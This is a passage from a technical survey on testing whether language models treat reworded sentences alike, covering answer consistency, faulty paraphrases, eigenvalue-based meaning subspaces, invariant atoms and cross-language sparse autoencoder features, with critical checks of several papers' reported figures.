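Repeating the same prompt can change how a result should be interpreted. On the coherence task, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating under both wordings for 62% of summaries, and Llama 3 8B did so for 67%. When the same wording was repeated, DeepSeek gave the same rating only 67% of the time and Llama always did, so noise could explain most of DeepSeek's disagreement but none of Llama's. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their brittleness scores are upper limits on the effect of the alterations. Faghih and colleagues always took the model's most probable output, which removes random sampling, although models run on a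 company's servers can still vary slightly between runs.

### Faulty paraphrases

A rewording that changes a question's meaning can make a good model look inconsistent, because the correct answer may now be different. If 5% of rewordings are faulty in this way and the faults fall at random, 23% of questions with five rewordings have at least one faulty version (1 − 0.95⁵). A model that understood every question perfectly could appear inconsistent on all of those questions. Worst-wording accuracy is affected most, since one faulty rewording is enough to fail a question, while a single faulty rewording usually doesn't change a majority vote over wordings.

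Faults in rewordings are often subtle. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) rejected rewordings of survey questions that replaced "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary", and kept 89 of 108 pairs. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), one question asked which two terms describe weather, and a reworded option read "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The option kept its content but was no longer two terms.

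Researchers check whether rewordings keep the original meaning by machine, by hand or both. Faghih and colleagues used a language model to check whether each original question and its rewording were interchangeable, then a second model to check whether each implied the other. Five annotators reviewed about 1,250 of these pairs and agreed with the automatic check on 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark, so an error rate of 5% is realistic even after careful filtering.

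*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) required two independent models to approve each rewording, which left 262 of 285. It found no reliable change in the average behaviour of four models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave native speakers a list of disqualifying changes, including a flipped negation, a different number, and a swapped subject and object.

Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks of whether the rewordings kept each question's meaning for future work. As indirect evidence, they report that models were equally accurate on the first and last rewordings of each question. This suggests the two sets were equally difficult, but both could have drifted from the original meaning.

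Faghih and colleagues also measured how much the strictness of the check matters. On GSM8K, they compared their usual filter with one that also required GPT-5's approval, and recorded how often the original answer and the majority answer got different grades:

| Model | Usual filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
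| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

A third to a half of the apparent inconsistency disappeared for the two GPT models, but it hardly changed for the two weaker models. The GPT figures are based on small counts, around 30 questions or fewer, and the stricter filter also left slightly fewer rewordings per question. Still, the results suggest that faulty paraphrases will make up a growing share of the failures in these tests as models improve.

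### From answers to causes

Behavioural tests cannot show why a model answers inconsistently. The model may have misread one wording, failed to retrieve a fact, or retrieved it and then chosen a different answer, and all three can produce the same wrong response. Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer under at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not retrieve it reliably. In support, they report that six of seven models answered more SimpleQA questions correctly after writing their own rewordings of the questions.

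But most of these models also attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its incorrect answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. The gain in correct answers could come from better retrieval or from more guessing.

These tests also cannot show whether a consistent answer depends on the right cue, because rewording leaves misleading cues in place, such as the ward number in the pneumonia example. Exposing such a cue requires edits that change the meaning, such as moving the patient to another ward while keeping the symptoms the same. Detecting over-invariance also requires edits that change the meaning.

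Despite these limits, rewording a question and comparing the answers takes little work, and it works on commercial models whose hidden states are not public. The method of Dasgupta and colleagues needs both rewordings and access to the model's internals. Disagreement between answers can also signal individual errors, and a later section compares this signal with internal ones. To justify the extra work, an internal measure would have to predict changes in answers more accurately than a few rewordings do, predict them from a single run, or identify their cause.

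## Geometric measurement: separating meaning from wording with paired sentences

Geometric tests compare hidden states instead of answers. Researchers give a model a sentence, several rewordings of it and several sentences with a different meaning, and measure how far and in which directions the hidden state moves. Dasgupta and colleagues use these movements to find a subspace that should carry a sentence's meaning. Their idea is sound, but some of their published figures don't match their description of the method.

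### The sentences and the models

Dasgupta and colleagues arrange their sentences in groups of 41, each with an original sentence (the anchor), 20 rewordings of it and 20 sentences that change its meaning. The first dataset had ten groups, on topics such as cats, calculus and sourdough bread. An expanded version has 1,400 groups from 13 domains, or 57,400 sentences in total.

Half of the meaning changes are soft, meaning they alter one element but keep the topic. For example, "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats" becomes "Describe the sleeping behavior of ...". The other half are hard changes, which switch to a different topic, such as the migration of monarch butterflies. Ten rewordings, five soft changes and five hard changes from each group are used to find the subspace, and the rest are held out for evaluation.

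The soft changes help the method reject directions that track only sentence form. They usually keep the anchor's sentence form and most of its words, while the rewordings often turn a question into a command. A direction that tracked only sentence form would therefore move more under rewording than under a soft change.

The nine models are openly available and have between 4 and 16 billion parameters. They include versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen 2.5.

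### From displacements to a subspace

For each group and each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the anchor's hidden state from the hidden state of each variant. This gives ten displacements for rewordings and ten for changes of meaning.
2. Multiply each displacement d by its own transpose to get the matrix ddᵀ, and average these matrices over the ten rewordings to get S_sp. Do the same for the ten changes of meaning to get S_sc. For any direction v of length one, vᵀS_sp v is the average squared movement along v under rewording, and vᵀS_sc v is the average squared movement when the meaning changes.
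3. Look for directions with a large ratio λ = vᵀS_sc v / vᵀS_sp v. At a maximum the derivative is zero, which gives S_sc v = λS_sp v. This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, for which standard software exists.
4. Add a small number ε to the movement under rewording in every direction, because it is zero in most directions and the ratio would otherwise be infinite. The equation becomes S_sc v = λ(S_sp + εI)v, where I is the identity matrix. Dasgupta and colleagues give 0.0001 as an example of ε.
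5. Keep the 32 directions with the largest λ. They are generally not perpendicular, so replace them with 32 perpendicular directions of length one that span the same subspace. These are the columns of U.
6. Use U to split each hidden state into its projection and the nuisance component.

Dasgupta and colleagues call S_sp and S_sc covariances, but a covariance subtracts the average displacement first. S_sp and S_sc keep the average, so a shift that all ten rewordings share also counts as movement, as the method requires.

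Step 5 preserves the subspace but mixes the individual directions, so most columns of U no longer have their own ratios. The follow-up work on invariant atoms tries to address this problem.

As the theory section explained, a model's predictions do not determine the angles between its hidden states, and this is also a problem for steps 4 and 5. If ε were zero and S_sp had no zero directions, the ratios in step 3 would be the same after any invertible linear change of coordinates. But adding the same ε in every direction and projecting orthogonally both depend on the choice of coordinates.

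### A small example

Suppose that hidden states have only three axes and that the sampled sentences move them as follows:

| | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared movement under rewording | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared movement when meaning changes | 5 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Ratio with ε = 0.0001 | 1.25 | 16 | 100 |

On the first two axes, S_sp = diag(4, 0.25) and S_sc = diag(5, 4). Representations move most along the first axis when the meaning changes, but they move almost as much along it under rewording. The second axis is 16 times as sensitive to meaning as to wording, so the eigenvalue method ranks it higher.

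Principal component analysis (PCA) would choose the first axis because it finds the directions along which data vary most, whatever the cause. Contrastive PCA subtracts instead of dividing. It finds directions with a large value of S_sc − αS_sp, where the researcher chooses α. In the example, the first axis scores 5 − 4α and the second scores 4 − 0.25α, so the second scores higher only if α is above about 0.27.

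The eigenvalue method is equivalent to rescaling the space and then applying ordinary PCA to the changes of meaning. The rescaling, called whitening, divides each axis by the typical distance that rewording moves a sentence along it. In the example, the first axis shrinks by a factor of 2 and the second doubles, so the squared movements when the meaning changes go from 5 to 5/4 = 1.25 on the first axis and from 4 to 4 × 4 = 16 on the second. In general, the substitution u = (S_sp + εI)^½ v turns the equation in step 4 into an ordinary eigenvalue problem for the rescaled changes of meaning.

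The third axis shows the method's weakness. The hidden state barely moves along it when the meaning changes, yet it has the highest ratio, 0.01/0.0001 = 100, because none of the sampled paraphrases moved the hidden state in that direction. If an eleventh paraphrase moved it by 0.1 along this axis, which is the typical movement there when the meaning changes, the ratio would drop to about 10 and the second axis would rank first. Raising ε to 0.001 would have the same effect.

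In a real model, most directions resemble the third axis, because ten rewordings produce no movement in at least 4,086 of 4,096 dimensions. The value of ε can therefore strongly affect which directions the method selects.

### What Dasgupta and colleagues report

In an example layer profile from Dasgupta and colleagues, the largest eigenvalues rise steadily with depth, most steeply in the middle and late layers. They interpret this as a sign that stable representations of meaning emerge at particular depths. Because raw eigenvalues would favour late layers, they divide each eigenvalue by the sum of the positive eigenvalues at the same layer before comparing layers.

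To test the subspace, they average the hidden states in each group and take the difference Δ between the averages of two groups, such as cats and France. Nuisance energy is the share of this difference, measured in squared length, that the subspace misses:

E = ‖(I − UUᵀ)Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

If Δ has a length of 10 and the part outside the subspace has a length of 1, the nuisance energy is 1/100 = 0.01. In a summary of three groups and all nine models, the values range from 0.0105 to 0.0231, so 32 directions capture about 98–99% of the difference between topics. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 32 random directions would on average capture only 0.8%.

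Dasgupta and colleagues also give PCA and contrastive PCA 32 directions each. On the expanded dataset, the nuisance energies for Llama, written as percentages, are:

| Layer | PCA | Contrastive PCA | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2% | 3.2% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 55.8% | 6.8% | 0.50% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 0.85% |
| 12 | 95.7% | 5.9% | 0.53% |
| 16 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 0.47% |

A comparison across five models gives similar results. The eigenvalue method stays below 0.014 at every layer after layer 0, while PCA ranges from about 0.26 to 0.73. The eigenvalue method also outperforms both alternatives at model attribution, which a later section covers.

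A smaller comparison in four models suggests that the result depends on how a sentence's hidden states are reduced to a single vector. At layer 3, averaging the hidden states of all tokens gave 1.5 to 6 times as much nuisance energy as using only the last token's.

The ambiguity test uses three kinds of edit. Clear rewordings include harmless typos and grammatical changes. Borderline edits change punctuation, scope or what a phrase attaches to, as in the example of the man with a telescope. Clear changes of meaning include negations, reversed roles and changed quantifiers, such as replacing "not every student" with "no student". The method's nuisance energy, averaged over the models, was 0.0122 for clear rewordings at layer 3 and 0.0123 for clear changes of meaning at layer 4. For borderline edits it was 0.0230 at layer 3 and 0.0084 at layer 4. PCA and contrastive PCA had higher values in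 every case.

### Do the figures fit the description?

Dasgupta and colleagues do not report the following checks, which use only their published figures and the number of sentences they give for each fit.

Ten displacements span at most ten dimensions, so S_sc has a rank of at most ten. The equation in step 4 then has at most ten positive eigenvalues, but the method keeps 32 directions. At least 22 of them have an eigenvalue of zero, so none of the sampled changes of meaning moves along them. Software still returns 32 directions, but rounding errors and the details of the algorithm determine which ones fill the last 22 places.

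The layer profile nevertheless has a line for each of the 32 eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale, which cannot display zero. Either the lower lines are rounding errors or the fit used more than ten changes of meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues rank the directions by eigenvalue, so their observation that higher-ranked directions consistently have larger eigenvalues is true by definition.

The small sample also affects how to interpret the size of the subspace, because with ten changes of meaning per fit, the result would have low rank for any model. *research paradigm*, a web page about Zhong's research, describes the finding as "structured low-rank invariant subspaces" and suggests that language models capture a stable core of meaning.

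#### The comparison with PCA

The PCA figures raise a bigger problem. Every direction with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of the 20 displacements used in the fit. This follows from rewriting the equation as v = (S_sp + εI)⁻¹S_sc v/λ. The vector S_sc v is a combination of the meaning displacements, and multiplying it by the inverse matrix only rescales it and adds a combination of the rewording displacements.

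Dasgupta and colleagues describe fitting PCA to the anchor, the rewordings and the changes of meaning together. One group has 21 points, whose differences span at most 20 dimensions. PCA with 32 components therefore keeps all of these dimensions, including every direction with a positive eigenvalue, so those directions cannot capture anything that PCA misses.

At layer 1 of Llama, PCA reportedly misses 73% of the difference between two topics, while the eigenvalue method misses 0.25%. Under the procedure as described, this could happen only if the 22 directions with zero eigenvalues captured almost everything that the sampled sentences missed. 22 random directions would capture about 0.5% of it. The low figures for contrastive PCA are similarly hard to explain, because its directions with nonzero eigenvalues are also combinations of the 20 displacements.

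The two tables that compare the methods on Llama don't fully agree either. At layers 1 and 4, their values match to four decimal places. At layers 8 and 12, nuisance energy for PCA is 0.52 and 0.59 in one table but 0.89 and 0.96 in the other. The second table uses the expanded dataset, which could explain the differences but makes the exact matches surprising.

#### Were the groups pooled?

Pooling sentences from several groups could explain some of this. Four groups would supply 40 changes of meaning, enough for 32 positive eigenvalues, and PCA would then have to leave some directions out. But Dasgupta and colleagues describe separate fits in several places and stress that each topic has its own local subspace. The main hint of pooling is in their test on web search queries, where they apply a fixed subspace from their dataset to each model without saying which group or groups it came from.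 The code they list on the project's web page could show whether they pooled groups.

Even with pooling, the highest PCA values would be hard to explain. Random directions would miss about 99.2% of the difference between two topics, and PCA reportedly misses 96.9% at layer 16. PCA would then be barely better than chance, even though it selects the directions of greatest variation in data that contain many changes of topic. Until someone explains these figures, the method's large advantage over PCA is not good evidence for it.

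If the groups were in fact pooled, the subspace would be more useful for diagnosis than the paper's description suggests. The discovery half of the expanded dataset contains 14,000 rewordings, more than the number of dimensions, so every direction could have some sampled movement. The choice of ε would probably matter less, and one subspace could serve many topics.

#### Large eigenvalues and the layer profile

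Large eigenvalues are also weak evidence, because random data can produce them. Suppose all 20 displacements are random unit vectors and the labels "rewording" and "change of meaning" are arbitrary. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a direction along one of the meaning displacements has a squared movement of about 0.1 for the meaning group, because one of the ten vectors lies along it, and almost none for the rewording group. With ε = 0.0001, the ratio is about 1,000. Swapping the labels would give equally large ratios. The difference would disappear on new sentences, so the ratio needs to be measured on held-out sentences.

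The rise with depth may partly reflect the scale of the hidden states. If all hidden states at one layer were twice as large as at another, squared movements would be four times as large. The eigenvalues would also quadruple for directions in which the sampled rewordings produced no movement, if ε stayed the same. Hidden states seem to spread out with depth in at least one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found between two prompts in that model was far larger at the last layer than at the first.

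Dividing by the sum of the positive eigenvalues removes this effect of scale but can hide differences between layers. To choose a layer for some analyses, Dasgupta and colleagues calculate the top 32 eigenvalues' share of this sum. If at most ten eigenvalues are positive, that share is 100% at every layer. For the component swaps, covered in the section on interventions, they instead use the four layers with the largest leading eigenvalues.

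### What nuisance energy leaves out

Even if all the figures are correct, nuisance energy tests only one of the two conditions for invariance. It measures how much of the difference between topics lies inside the subspace, but not how much of the change caused by rewording lies there. A subspace that included every direction would have a nuisance energy of zero without removing any effect of wording.

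Layer 0 shows that a method can get a perfect nuisance energy score even where the hidden state contains almost nothing about the topic. Dasgupta and colleagues include the embedding layer, where the vector for a token does not yet depend on the words before it. A question mark has the same vector there after a question about cats as after one about France. At layer 0, which appears to be this embedding layer, both PCA and the eigenvalue method have a nuisance energy of 0.0000 in all five models. This is probably because nearly all the sentences end in a question mark or a full stop, so the vectors differ along at most one line.

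At the other layers, nuisance energy doesn't follow the same trend as the eigenvalues. In Mistral, for example, it is 0.0028 at layer 1 and 0.0027 at layer 31, with no steady decline in between. If the eigenvalues show that invariance strengthens with depth, nuisance energy does not confirm it.

The ambiguity test has a related problem. For a clear rewording, nearly all the movement should be in the nuisance component, so the nuisance energy should be close to 1. Dasgupta and colleagues treat low values as better for all three kinds of edit and report 0.0122 for clear rewordings. If this figure measures the movement from a sentence to its rewording, then about 99% of that movement lies inside the subspace that rewording is supposed to leave unchanged. If it instead measures the difference between topics, as in the main test, it is weak evidence of how the method handles ambiguous edits.

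Differences between topics are also easier to capture than the differences that matter most for catching errors. A model that confuses a country's language with its currency has identified the topic but is answering the wrong question. The fit may favour broad topics because S_sc averages squared movements. If hard changes moved the hidden state three times as far as soft changes, they would contribute nine times as much, or 90% of the total.

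A more informative test would use held-out sentences and measure the ratio of movement within the subspace separately for soft and hard changes. Rewordings should cause little movement there, and both soft and hard changes should cause a lot. Component swaps test this indirectly by comparing the effect of taking the projection from a rewording with the effect of taking it from a sentence with a different meaning.

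### Shared words as a competing explanation

Hidden states can also look alike because sentences share words. Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, studied this in an English-to-German translation model. Their main dataset contains 1,169 active-passive pairs such as "She took the book" and "The book was taken by her". For each neuron (one entry of the hidden state), they averaged the activation over the words of each sentence, then calculated how strongly the averages for the active sentences correlated with those for the passive ones.

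Many neurons had strong correlations, as one would expect if they encoded meaning, but Patel and colleagues reproduced part of this pattern in each of two control experiments. In one, they replaced every word with a random word and kept only the sentence length, which preserved information about word positions. In the other, they kept the words but removed the position information. When neither words nor positions matched, correlations were only between −0.27 and 0.31.

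They concluded that similar word choice and sentence length explained most of the similarity between paraphrases. By a measure like theirs, "Rose likes Josh" and "Josh likes Rose" could look like paraphrases, because they have the same words and length.

The soft changes in Dasgupta and colleagues' dataset offer some protection against this problem, since they often share more words with the anchor than the rewordings do. The hard changes offer less, because they share few content words with the anchor. Control experiments like those of Patel and colleagues would show how much of the result comes from individual words. For example, one could refit the subspace after shuffling the words in every sentence. If the ratios on held-out sentences stayed just as high, the subspace would mostly reflect vocabulary.

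Patel and colleagues also give a reason to study subspaces instead of single neurons. They could not find individual neurons that distinguished active from passive sentences, but shifting many neurons together changed some translations from passive to active. The model therefore seems to spread this information over many neurons, so capturing it requires a direction rather than a single neuron.

### Where in the model do equivalent sentences converge?

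The rising eigenvalues reported by Dasgupta and colleagues fit earlier probing studies they cite, in which lower layers encoded mostly words and syntax, while higher layers encoded more context and meaning. Patel and colleagues found that correlations between paraphrases became weaker in higher layers. This can also fit if those correlations come mainly from shared words and positions, because they should then fade as later layers transform the input. High similarity in an early layer is therefore compatible with a high ratio in a late one.

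Translations allow a stricter test, because two languages can express the same content with few words in common. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* compares a model's reasoning about the same problem in different languages. The study trained two sparse autoencoders at each selected layer and rewarded one for producing similar features across languages. The reward raised two measures of similarity at nearly every layer.

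The study then swapped the values of shared features between languages during the model's computation and measured how much the output changed. Greater similarity did not consistently make the features more interchangeable. The layer where translations look most alike is therefore not necessarily the best place to attach a diagnostic tool, because the model may use the similar features differently in each language.

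### Changes of meaning as rotations

*Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2026) treats a change of meaning as movement along the surface of a sphere, whereas the methods so far treat it as movement in a straight line. Freenor and Alvarez study embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector for purposes such as search. The vectors in the study all have the same length, so they can be scaled to lie on a sphere with a radius of one.

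RISE learns a change such as negation from pairs of sentences. For each pair, it rotates the original sentence's vector to a fixed reference point and applies the same rotation to the negated sentence's vector. It then records the direction and length of the shortest path between the two rotated vectors on the sphere where the vectors lie. Averaging these paths gives a prototype path for negation. To predict the vector for the negation of a new sentence, RISE uses the reverse rotation to move the prototype path so that it starts at the new sentence's vector, then follows the path to its end.

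Freenor and Alvarez tested three embedding models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. They used GPT-4.5 to write 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in each language. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted vector and the true one, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average across models and languages was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for turning a statement into a conditional and 0.762 for making it more polite. A prototype learned in one language kept 77–95% of its effectiveness in the others, measured against random predictions.

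These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the sentences were to begin with. If a sentence and its negation already have a cosine similarity of 0.8, predicting no change would score 0.8. Neither of the two main baselines makes this prediction.

One of these baselines, the average difference between the paired vectors, performs almost as well as RISE. It also respects the shape of the sphere but omits the rotation to a common reference point:

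| Test | RISE | Average difference | One rotation for all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical pairs (BLiMP) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Related sentences (SICK) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Transfer between languages | 0.74–0.89 | 0.72–0.91 | 0.25–0.62 |

A separate table lists lower scores for RISE on SICK, between 0.62 and 0.74 depending on the model. Either way, the close match with the average difference means the extra rotation adds little. The directions of change seem regular enough for a simpler method to find.

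Freenor and Alvarez also prove that applying two small changes in either order gives nearly the same result. The proof depends only on the geometry of the sphere and would apply equally to two random small movements, so it provides no evidence about how models represent language, although Freenor and Alvarez present it as strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis.

Like the work of Dasgupta and colleagues, the study finds that changes of meaning follow regular patterns. It goes further in that a single prototype of negation applies to sentences on many subjects and in several languages, while the eigenvalue method, as described, fits a new subspace for each anchor. However, the study uses embedding models rather than the language models whose answers a diagnostic tool would monitor, and it does not examine how the patterns develop from layer to layer.

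A consistent direction alone cannot identify a change in meaning, because changes in wording can have one too. Making a request more polite mostly preserves its content, yet politeness scored only 0.026 below negation. A method therefore needs to compare the two kinds of change, as the eigenvalue method does.

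## Sparse feature dictionaries tested for invariance

Transparency requires directions that a person can name and check, and a subspace alone does not provide them. Researchers try to find them with a dictionary of features, a long list of directions chosen so that each input can be represented with only a few. Ahtesham and Zhong built such a dictionary for changes of meaning and called its entries invariant atoms. Other groups have tested the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders for invariance.

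### Why a subspace does not fix its axes

Suppose two perpendicular axes span the subspace for questions about countries. Moving along the first changes the country, and moving along the second changes the requested attribute. Replacing "France" with "Spain" moves the hidden state by (3, 0), and replacing "language" with "currency" moves it by (0, 3).

If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, the same two movements become (2.1, −2.1) and (2.1, 2.1). Each new axis mixes the country with the thing asked about, but the plane and every projection onto it stay the same. In general, replacing U with UR, for any rotation R, gives (UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. Nuisance energy depends only on UUᵀ, so it gives no basis for choosing one set of axes over another.

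Each change in the example uses only one of the original axes but both of the rotated ones. A method that prefers sparse descriptions, and so limits the number of axes per change, would therefore choose the original axes. This works only if changes of meaning consist of a few recurring components. Ahtesham and Zhong hypothesize that they do, and that these components stay the same under rewording.

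### Learning invariant atoms

Their dataset has 64,093 sentences in 1,400 groups. Each group contains an anchor sentence and, on average, 24 rewordings in eight styles (such as formal, casual and verbose) and 21 variants with seven types of changed meaning (such as negation, or a different entity or quantity). One anchor is a question about how battery storage is characterized in renewable energy. A casual rewording begins "What's the deal with battery storage", and a variant with a changed meaning replaces "battery" with "capacitor". Mistral 7B wrote the rewordings and the variants with changed meanings, and the researchers inspected a sample by hand.

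The method standardizes each entry of the last token's hidden state by subtracting its average over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the anchor's standardized state from a variant's gives a displacement Δz. The 256 atoms are the columns of a matrix A, which the paper calls a frame. An encoder calculates WΔz + b, which has one coefficient per atom, then keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The result is α, and Aα is the reconstructed displacement.

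Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

- **Reconstruction:** the average of ‖Δz − Aα‖² over changes of meaning. It is small when 32 atoms reproduce the movement well.
- **Nuisance suppression:** the average of ‖AᵀΔz‖² over rewordings. It is small when rewording causes little movement along the atoms.
- **Stress:** algebraically the same as nuisance suppression, so it only raises that term's weight from 0.5 to 0.8.
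- **Orthogonality:** ‖AᵀA − I‖², which is zero when the atoms are perpendicular and have length one.

The first stage of training produces one frame for all sentences. The second adds local reweighting, in which a small network takes the anchor's hidden state as input and multiplies each atom by a number between 0 and 2. The same directions can then have different weights for a question about cats and one about calculus. When the researchers let the directions vary with the sentence, reconstruction collapsed.

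### The selectivity ratio

To test a frame, Ahtesham and Zhong measure ‖AᵀΔz‖² for each held-out change of meaning and divide it by the average for held-out rewordings in the same group. The selectivity ratio is the average of these quotients. A ratio above 1 means the frame responds more strongly to changes of meaning than to rewording.

| Model | Shared frame | With local reweighting | Reconstruction only | Random frame |
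|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.27 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.88 | 1.98 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.59 | 2.12 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.63 | 1.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4 9B | 2.05 | 2.19 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek MoE 16B | 1.05 | 1.26 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 1.68 | 1.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The last column compares how far the hidden states themselves moved. A frame of 256 random perpendicular directions in a 4,096-dimensional space captures about 6% of the squared length of any displacement, whatever its cause, so this share cancels out of the ratio. The values of 0.57–0.86 are therefore ratios of squared distances. Their square roots mean that a change of meaning typically moved the hidden state only about 75–93% as far as a rewording did.

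A tool that measured similarity in meaning by the raw distance between hidden states would often rank these sentences in the wrong order. It would place a question about capacitors closer to the anchor than a casual rewording of the question about batteries. One likely reason is that the rewordings often rewrite the whole sentence, while many changes of meaning replace one word.

The result depends on the choice of edits. Ahtesham and Zhong also tested 210 pairs from outside the training data, in which both kinds of edit were small. On these pairs, random frames had ratios of 1.32 in Qwen and 1.54 in Mistral, so edits that changed the meaning moved the hidden state further than edits that didn't.

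### What the selectivity consists of

The reconstruction-only frames use the same encoder but drop the other loss terms, so they resemble an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on displacements. They reconstruct changes of meaning slightly better than the full method but are about as selective as random frames. Removing only the two suppression terms has nearly the same effect in the two models tested. This is good evidence that sparsity alone does not produce invariance and that training needs examples of rewording.

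The average ratio hides large differences between types of change. In Llama, the shared frame's ratio was 3.80 for negation and 2.32 for changes of time, but 0.82 for changes of attribute and 0.56 for changes of entity. The attribute and entity ratios were below 1 in all six models with a published breakdown. Changing the entity, such as asking about Spain instead of France, therefore tends to produce a weaker response than rewording does, even in the learned frame. Local reweighting raised both the attribute and entity ratios above 1 in Gemma but not in Mistral.

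Ahtesham and Zhong's figures for Qwen imply that the training also suppressed the response to meaning. Averaged over the eight styles, the response to rewording was about 11 in the learned frame and 3,200 in a PCA frame, or about 300 times higher. But selectivity only doubled, from 0.76 in the PCA frame to 1.63 in the learned frame, so the response to changes of meaning must have been roughly 140 times lower in the learned frame.

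The most likely explanation for the 300-fold drop is that training made the atoms much shorter. Shorter atoms lower the suppression loss, and the encoder can compensate with larger coefficients. The orthogonality term should discourage this shrinking, but its weight is small, and removing it hardly changed selectivity in the two models tested. Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge that the lower response does not by itself show that the atoms point further away from the directions of rewording. The doubled ratio is therefore better evidence of invariance than the drop.

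A useless frame can also have high selectivity. When the directions could vary with the sentence, the ratio reached 40 in one model, but the reconstructed displacements barely resembled the real ones.

Even the successful frames describe each change only partially. The 32 chosen atoms account for roughly 40–55% of the squared length of a displacement, with the weight spread over the equivalent of 21–24 equally active atoms. When the researchers allowed only four atoms in Llama, the share fell to about 16%. Someone trying to read what changed in a one-word edit would have to interpret some twenty atoms and would still miss about half of the displacement.

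### Do the atoms recur and transfer?

If the data determine the axes, separate training runs should find the same atoms. Ahtesham and Zhong trained five frames per model with different random seeds. They matched atoms one to one between each pair of frames to maximize the total absolute cosine similarity. Matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.659 to 0.770, depending on the model, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. Between 24% and 47% of atoms had a match with a similarity above 0.9.

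This is far more agreement than chance would produce, but all five runs started from the same PCA directions. Training moved the atoms far from these directions, to an average similarity of about 0.3. Still, runs with the same start may end with similar axes even if other sets of axes would fit equally well. Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge this and do not claim that the atoms are unique. Only runs with independent starts could show whether the axes come from the model or from the initialization.

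The frames also transfer to new groups of sentences. One test excluded 284 of the 1,400 groups from training, although the training set could still include related groups on the same topics. Reconstructions kept 95–98% of their cosine similarity to the true displacements. The shared frame's selectivity fell in every model, to between 0.96 and 1.76, but stayed above 1 in six of the seven.

Local reweighting lost its advantage in this test, and the shared frame did better on new groups in all seven models. In Gemma, local reweighting's selectivity dropped from 2.28 on familiar groups to 1.13 on new ones, while the shared frame's dropped from 1.67 to 1.30. What the reweighting network learned seems to be partly specific to the anchors it saw in training.

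How well the frames transferred to new styles of rewording depended on the style. Frames trained without questions and passive sentences were at least as selective on those styles as on the ones they were trained on. Frames trained without simplified and verbose rewordings kept only 60–69% of their selectivity on those styles, although their selectivity ratio stayed above 1.

Selectivity also depends on which model writes the sentences. Frames trained on Mistral's sentences became more selective on Qwen's, but frames trained on Qwen's sentences lost a third to two-thirds of their selectivity on Mistral's. A frame's score on one model's paraphrases is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another's.

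The shared frame's advantage over random frames was much smaller on the 210 outside pairs than on the main dataset, where its ratio was about twice that of a random frame in both models. On the outside pairs, its ratio was 1.61 in Qwen, against 1.32 for a random frame, and 1.68 in Mistral, against 1.54. Suppressing the response to rewording seems to help most when the rewordings are large, as they are in the training data.

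#### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Two further tests use a sentence's signature, A₀ᵀz, where A₀ is the shared frame and z is the standardized hidden state. In the first, Ahtesham and Zhong trained a classifier to identify the type of meaning change from the signature, then applied it to lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model. Accuracy was 85–87% before fine-tuning and changed by at most one point. But PCA signatures were just as accurate and about as stable, so the result is little evidence of an advantage specific to atoms.

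In the second test, the researchers checked whether a signature identifies a sentence's meaning. For each held-out rewording, they searched the 1,400 anchors for the one with the most similar signature. The correct anchor came first in 29–46% of cases, depending on the model. This beats PCA signatures of the same size (20–29%) and chance (under 0.1%). Some errors may be near misses, since the anchors cover only 274 topics.

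The full hidden state did better than the signature in five of the seven models. The atoms helped mainly with styles that are hard to match. In Mistral, they raised the success rate for rewordings phrased as commands from 31% to 41%, but lowered it for formal ones from 70% to 68%. A compact signature could still be useful for search. But to check whether two sentences mean the same thing, it would need to recognize far more than half of all paraphrases.

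### Features shared across six languages

Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn from single hidden states instead of displacements, so they need no paired sentences. Their dictionaries usually have thousands of features, and researchers can try to describe each one by reading the texts that activate it. Their training does not reward invariance, so researchers have to test for it afterwards.

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced in the previous section, ran such a test on school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. It tested five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 per model. Of the 8,192 to 12,288 features, 128 were active at each position in the model's written reasoning.

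With ordinary autoencoders, the share of active features common to both language versions of the same problem varied widely by model. It was 87–96% in Gemma 3 4B but only 4–6% in Llama 3.2 3B. In the two Qwen models, it rose with depth from 11–15% to 50–62%.

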